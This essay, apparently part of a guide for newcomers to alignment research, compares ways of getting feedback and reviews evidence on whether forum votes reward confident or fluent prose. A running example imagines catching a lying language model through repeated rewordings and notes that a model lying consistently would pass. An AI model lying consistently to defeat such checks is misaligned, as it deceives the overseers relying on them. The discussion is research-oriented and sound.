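| Route | Speed | Depth | Reviewers | Unknown authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment thread | Hours or days, if anyone replies | Varies from a remark to a long technical exchange | Whoever is interested | Can post once a moderator approves |
| In-depth reviews of 2021 | After publication, for a few posts | The whole post | Three alignment researchers | Needed the reviewers to pick their post |
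| LessWrong's annual Review | More than a year | Mostly lasting value | LessWrong users and the authors themselves | Need a nomination |
| Conferences and other journals | About four months at best | Mostly details | Academics, few of them in alignment | Can submit, but have to learn the format |
| Alignment Journal | Hopes for about a month | Correctness, insight and value to researchers | Paid specialists, under current plans | Invitation only at first, with open submissions planned |

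The journal's standards are also narrower than the forums'. The editors want claims that would still matter if the particular model or dataset were forgotten, such as theorems, protocols and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". AUP would fit this description well. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* probably wouldn't, because the editors intend to reject reports of what somebody found inside a model unless the reports include a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also expect to turn away surveys without a deep synthesis and research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, both of which beginners often write. They welcome refutations of published results, which would give a critic some credit for finding an error.

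Every submission must already be public in a preprint archive under its authors' names, so reviewers will usually know whose work they are judging. The experiment with Vernon Smith's paper gives some reason to worry that this will influence them. The journal has an appeals process and plans to have an ombudsman hear complaints against editors. These may help with a plainly unfair decision, but not with a slight preference for familiar names.

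For now, the journal's organisers themselves rely on comment threads for criticism. When they announced the journal on LessWrong, a reader said the post seemed to address LessWrong users and might put off other academics. Asked for examples, the reader listed phrases such as "The Core Bet" and "credibly status-accruing". One organiser called the list specific and useful and promised more conventional wording. The later announcement of editors and scope uses none of the listed phrases, so this correction seems to have succeeded at every step, helped by a critic who pointed to the exact words and organisers who had asked for comments.

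## Whether votes reward confident prose

Votes can also mislead a newcomer about how to write. If readers upvote confident prose, a researcher without a supervisor will learn to sound confident even without good reason. Most of the evidence on this comes from Reddit and from experiments on how people judge AI advice. One study includes LessWrong votes, and a few of the site's users have compared karma with the length of comments and posts.

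### Confident, clear and justified

Confident prose contains few hedges, reads smoothly and reaches definite conclusions. Prose is clear if a reader can tell what the author claims and what would disprove it. Confidence is justified if it matches the author's evidence.

Suppose a newcomer thinks that a language model that lies will contradict itself if somebody asks it the same question in enough different ways. The post could open cautiously:

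> I think we might be able to catch a model lying by asking it one question in 20 wordings and checking whether the answers agree. I haven't tried this, and I don't know what would happen if a model told the same lie every time.

Or it could open with assurance:

> A lying model has to track two versions of the world, and its answers become inconsistent under repeated questioning. Asking one question in 20 wordings will therefore expose deception in any language model.

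Both openings are clear, and the idea is equally weak in both, because a model that told the same lie every time would pass the test. The cautious author mentions this problem, which gives a critic a place to start, while the assured author covers it up with an unsupported claim about how lying works. A confident opening would be justified if the author had tried the test on 100 models trained to lie and caught 95, although "any language model" would still be too strong.

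Even in the cautious opening, some hedges are more useful than others. The author could cut "I think we might be able to" without hiding anything a critic could use, but cutting the sentence about repeated lies would hide the main weakness.

The charge against voting has four premises:

1. Most readers can't check a technical claim.
2. They judge it by how fluent and assured the writing is.
3. They vote according to that judgement.
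4. Writers learn from the votes, and become more assured without becoming more accurate.

### Whether readers can check a claim

Rohin Shah doubts whether commenters know enough machine learning to judge a paper's details, which supports the first premise. An experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also supports it. People rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, giving correct answers an average of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Individual ratings varied so much that a randomly chosen correct answer would be rated above a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time. People also thought the incorrect answers gave them nearly as much information for judging accuracy as the correct ones did.

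Some readers of an alignment post work on the same subject, so they should be less swayed by confident prose. How well readers can judge a post also depends on its claim. Anyone can think of a model that lies consistently, and anyone could look up whether an odd token was a Reddit username, but few people could check a proof in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The idea that voters can't check what they read is most plausible for long technical posts, but readers who get lost in those may not vote, and nobody knows how many of them do.

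### Whether readers rely on tone

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged a partner's statements during a joint task. When the researchers added hedges to every wrong statement and none of the correct ones, people accepted 34% of the wrong statements, down from 59%, and rated them 17 points lower for correctness on a 100-point scale. Acceptance of the correct statements hardly changed.

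Relying on tone helped people in this case, since it makes sense to trust flat statements more than hedged ones if writers hedge where they are likely to be wrong. The researchers also tried a more realistic version, in which hedges were based on a sometimes mistaken estimate of uncertainty. People then rated hedged statements lower for correctness even when they were right, and accepted slightly more of the errors that had no hedge (62%, up from 56%). An author who hedges some claims may therefore make the others look more reliable than they are.

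Readers can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compares several styles of AI advice for people evaluating information. People felt more confident after advice in every style, including those that did not improve their accuracy. They liked best the advice that offered an alternative framing, and the authoritative "Oracle" style was no more popular than the more contemplative ones.

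These experiments support the second premise for people judging AI advice. But LessWrong's readers may be more suspicious of confident strangers, and they can see other people's objections in the comments.

### What LessWrong's voters rewarded

*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) is the only large study of argument and votes to include LessWrong. Its main source was Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Readers can give a "delta" to a reply that changed their mind, and about 1% of replies have one. The study covered 100,170 posts and 5.8 million replies from Change My View, and 25,841 posts and 708,807 replies from LessWrong.

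Na and DeDeo did not decide in advance what kinds of argument to look for. They started with words from a standard psychological dictionary that express tentativeness or certainty, and added two-word phrases containing them. They then measured how strongly the use of one expression predicts the use of another:

linkage = log₂ [P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))]

A linkage of 1 means that two expressions occur together twice as often as they would by chance. A clustering algorithm grouped strongly linked expressions, and the researchers added more words that fitted those groups. This produced six patterns of argument containing 1,506 words and phrases. The researchers found the patterns on Change My View, then looked for them on LessWrong.

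| Pattern | Typical phrases | Chance of a delta, Change My View | Score, Change My View | Score, LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and presumption | "completely irrelevant", "never said" | −19% | −0.10 | No clear effect |
| Definitions and clarity | "defined as", "distinction between" | −19% | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Deduction and certainty | "can't prove", "objectively true" | −20% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
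| Causes and examples | "mainly because", "certain contexts" | +23% | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Induction and probability | "more likely", "almost certainly" | +15% | No clear effect | −0.37 |
| Personal and anecdotal | "seemed like", "never felt" | +20% | +0.29 | +0.54 |

The abstract ranks personal experience as the pattern most likely to change minds, but the detailed results put causes and examples slightly ahead. LessWrong has no deltas, so its figures show only what people upvoted, which can differ from what changed their minds. On Change My View, for example, comments about probability changed minds unusually often but got no extra votes.

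The average LessWrong comment in the study scored 3.53, so the penalty for probability language is about a tenth of a typical score. This is awkward for a site that asks people to think in probabilities. The penalty seems to support the charge that votes reward confident prose, but voters also penalised the language of certainty, which they should have rewarded if the charge were right. The largest bonus went to personal comments, whose vocabulary includes "seemed like", which people often use to hedge.

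The six patterns don't measure confidence, however, because a comment matching any of them could be cautious or overconfident. "Almost certainly" and "quite possible" are in the same group, although the first expresses far more confidence, and "can't prove" is in the certainty group.

The results also vary by subject. Only personal comments had a clear advantage in LessWrong threads about AI and intelligence, where it was 0.32 points, and in threads about agents and utility functions. The claim that votes reward confident prose fits best in threads about money and risk, where comments expressing certainty gained 0.16 points and those expressing probability lost 0.16. For newcomers writing about alignment, the study gives no sign that voters prefer certainty and some sign that they like comments based on the writer's own experience. It covers only replies, so it doesn't show what earns votes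 for a post.

### What a much larger Reddit study found

Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) come closer to measuring hedging itself in *The Language of Approval*. Using 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities between May and September 2020, they estimated how much each feature of the writing changed the odds of a high score. They compared posts in the top quarter of a community's scores for the month with lower-scoring posts from the same community and day, and adjusted for the author's account age and record of posts, scores and removals.

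The last column of this table converts some of their results into the chance that an imaginary post gets a high score, if that chance would otherwise be 25%. In each row, one feature is a standard deviation higher, which is a fairly ordinary difference between two posts.

| Feature | Odds of a high score multiplied by | Chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | 1.43 | 32% |
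| Easier to read | 1.40 | 32% |
| More causal words, such as "because" | 1.02 | 25% |
| More tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |
| More of its sentences are questions | 0.71 | 19% |

Voters penalised hedging, but readability mattered far more. Goyal and colleagues report no significant bonus for words that express certainty. Newcomers, whose accounts were less than 90 days old, had 6% lower odds of a high score than others. They gained more from readable writing, which multiplied their odds by 1.65.

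Newcomers can still follow the advice to end a post with a question, despite the penalty for questions. The penalty is tied to the share of sentences that are questions, which a single question would hardly change in a long post. A newcomer looking for criticism also has more use for a good answer than for a few extra points.

These figures may not apply directly to LessWrong. Goyal and colleagues chose the communities that gave the most Reddit Gold, a paid award, which included forums about video games, memes and selfies. They left out anyone who hadn't posted in the first two weeks of May, so the study contains no first posts. Their causal claim also assumes that, after the adjustments, nothing unmeasured affects both the wording and the score. The quality of the idea could easily affect both. Someone with a weak idea has more reason to hedge, so part of the small penalty for hedging may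 be a penalty for weak ideas.

Style also leaves much of a score unexplained. A single model using the study's language features could pick the higher-scoring of two posts about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Talking to the crowd* (2015), an older study of six Reddit forums, found that a comment's informativeness and relevance helped predict its karma in most of them. Reputation mattered on AskScience, where members of the public ask scientists questions. That forum fits the first two premises quite well, since readers there may be unable to check an answer, but they seem to have relied more on who was writing than on how sure the writer sounded.

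### Long comments and popular posts

Readers can also see how long a text is without understanding it, and may take length as a sign of effort. In 2015 a LessWrong user compared the length of comments with their votes. For Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, average upvotes rose almost in proportion to length. For the month's top ten contributors as a group, upvotes rose only slightly with length, and some people's longer comments did worse than their short ones. Most people's longer comments also got more downvotes. For most users, length explained no more than a fifth of the variation in votes.

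Another user reanalysed about 3,100 of Yudkowsky's comments and 1,400 of Alexander's, partly using medians, because a few very popular comments can raise an average. Alexander's longer comments still got more votes, but the effect was much weaker for Yudkowsky. Others pointed out that the group result could mislead, because if the best writers also write the longest comments, length and votes will rise together even if each writer's short comments are better than their long ones.

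One reader suggested that people will read a long comment by Yudkowsky or Alexander because they expect it to be insightful. The reader had also seen Yudkowsky get many upvotes for a point that earned someone else few or none, but thought his long comments were usually especially insightful. A newcomer who writes equally long comments lacks the reputation that persuades people to read them.

In a later discussion, someone argued that a LessWrong post has to be long to get many votes, even if its point would fit in a paragraph or two. A frequent poster disagreed after comparing word counts with karma. They had recently spent about a month working full-time on two posts that scored 71 and 36, while three posts that took a few hours each scored 57, 60 and 121. They thought the quick posts did better because stories and speculation are more fun to read than technical details.

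To earn karma, the poster recommended an enticing title and introduction, a subject people were already arguing about, a conclusion that regulars already liked, and easy prose. They also advised avoiding AI, because the front page ranked AI posts lower by default, and thought that a thorough literature review would lose an author votes. Five posts by one established writer are weak evidence. But if the poster is right, a newcomer's careful alignment post may score badly because of its subject, however confident its prose is.

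### Whether writers learn from votes

Writers on other sites respond to approval. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which Reddit users who received many upvotes or an award later wrote posts that were even better received. In another study they cite, people whose posts went viral then posted more often and made their later posts more like the viral one.

A LessWrong newcomer would struggle to learn from votes that hedging lowers a post's chance of a high score. If a typical increase in tentative language reduces that chance from 25% to 24%, they would need tens of thousands of posts in each style to detect the difference. They are more likely to learn by imitating popular posts, but may copy the wrong features. An established researcher's confident tone might reflect years of work, or it might not have affected the votes.

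Some users try not to learn from votes. The frequent poster recommended ignoring karma and asking whether a post would have taught the author's former self a lot, and was proud of several posts with very low scores. Someone replied that authors have a reason to care about karma even if it is a poor measure of quality, because it affects how many people read a post. Newcomers have even more reason to care, since they also need karma to avoid rate limits.

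### AI text as a test of polish

Chatbots have created a natural test of whether voters reward fluency. Polished prose used to take skill or time, so it was some evidence of a careful author, but now anyone can produce it without either. If voters still reward it, AI-polished writing should do well.

Voters have sometimes rewarded prose written or edited with AI. In September 2025, a moderator criticised a lawyer's post about how to define a ban on artificial general intelligence because AI had edited it heavily. The post was the second most upvoted of its week, and the moderator worried that its success would make such writing seem normal. The moderator had recently failed to notice AI writing in a researcher's post. In the comments on LessWrong's 2025 policy on AI text, a user compared two comments from the same thread. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, compared with 1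 for the one written without it.

In these cases, readers may have been voting for the content rather than the polish. The moderator thought the lawyer's legal perspective was valuable, and a reader picked out a passage about thresholds in nuclear treaties as useful content that had clearly come from a person. Readers disagreed about how obvious the AI's involvement was. One skimmed the post and noticed nothing, while another ran it through a detector, which flagged about 60% of it as AI-written. The lawyer decided to stop using AI for editing so that readers would pay attention to the argument.

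Readers who recognise a chatbot's polish now hold it against a post, as midtermist12 found on the EA Forum. *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere* reports at least four LessWrong posts from 2026 written in a chatbot's style. At least two seemed valuable and sincere, but the style reduced its author's trust in the work behind such posts.

Readers may have turned against recognisable AI prose while still rewarding AI polish they don't notice. For example, Neel Nanda's AI-assisted posts were popular and passed LessWrong's detector. A commenter on the 2026 policy had never noticed AI-heavy writing done well, but may have read some without recognising it. Votes also can't measure how readers would respond to most newcomers' AI-written posts, because the site rejects them before anyone can vote.

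Votes on AI text are better evidence of whether readers reward fluency than of whether they reward confidence. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* warns that AI editing often adds qualifiers and changes words in ways that alter an author's meaning. The result can be smoother than the draft but less definite. It can also be more definite, for example if a chatbot turned the cautious opening about lying models into the assured one.

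### Norms that favour stated doubt

LessWrong has customs that should reduce the reward for sounding confident. New users learn to state beliefs as probabilities, and regulars remind each other to inform readers rather than persuade them. Many authors begin their posts with an "epistemic status", a line about how sure they are and why. *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere* begins with one that calls the post "something of a rant" and limits its claims to AI prose.

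This custom lets an author be both candid and readable. The newcomer with the lie test could write at the top, "I haven't tested this, and I don't know whether it would catch a model that lies consistently." The rest of the post could then explain the idea plainly, without a "might" in every sentence. Critics would know where to begin, and the Reddit results suggest that readers would appreciate the clarity. The note helps little if the author ignores it later in the post, or uses a general disclaimer to excuse claims they could have checked.

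No study has measured whether confident posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum are wrong more often than cautious ones, or whether they get more votes when they are equally accurate. Authors there often state probabilities, so researchers could test part of this by collecting old posts with numerical forecasts, checking what happened, and seeing whether overconfident authors earned more karma than well-calibrated ones with similar reputations. Arguments that make no forecast would need an experiment in which different readers see a cautious or a confident version of the same post.
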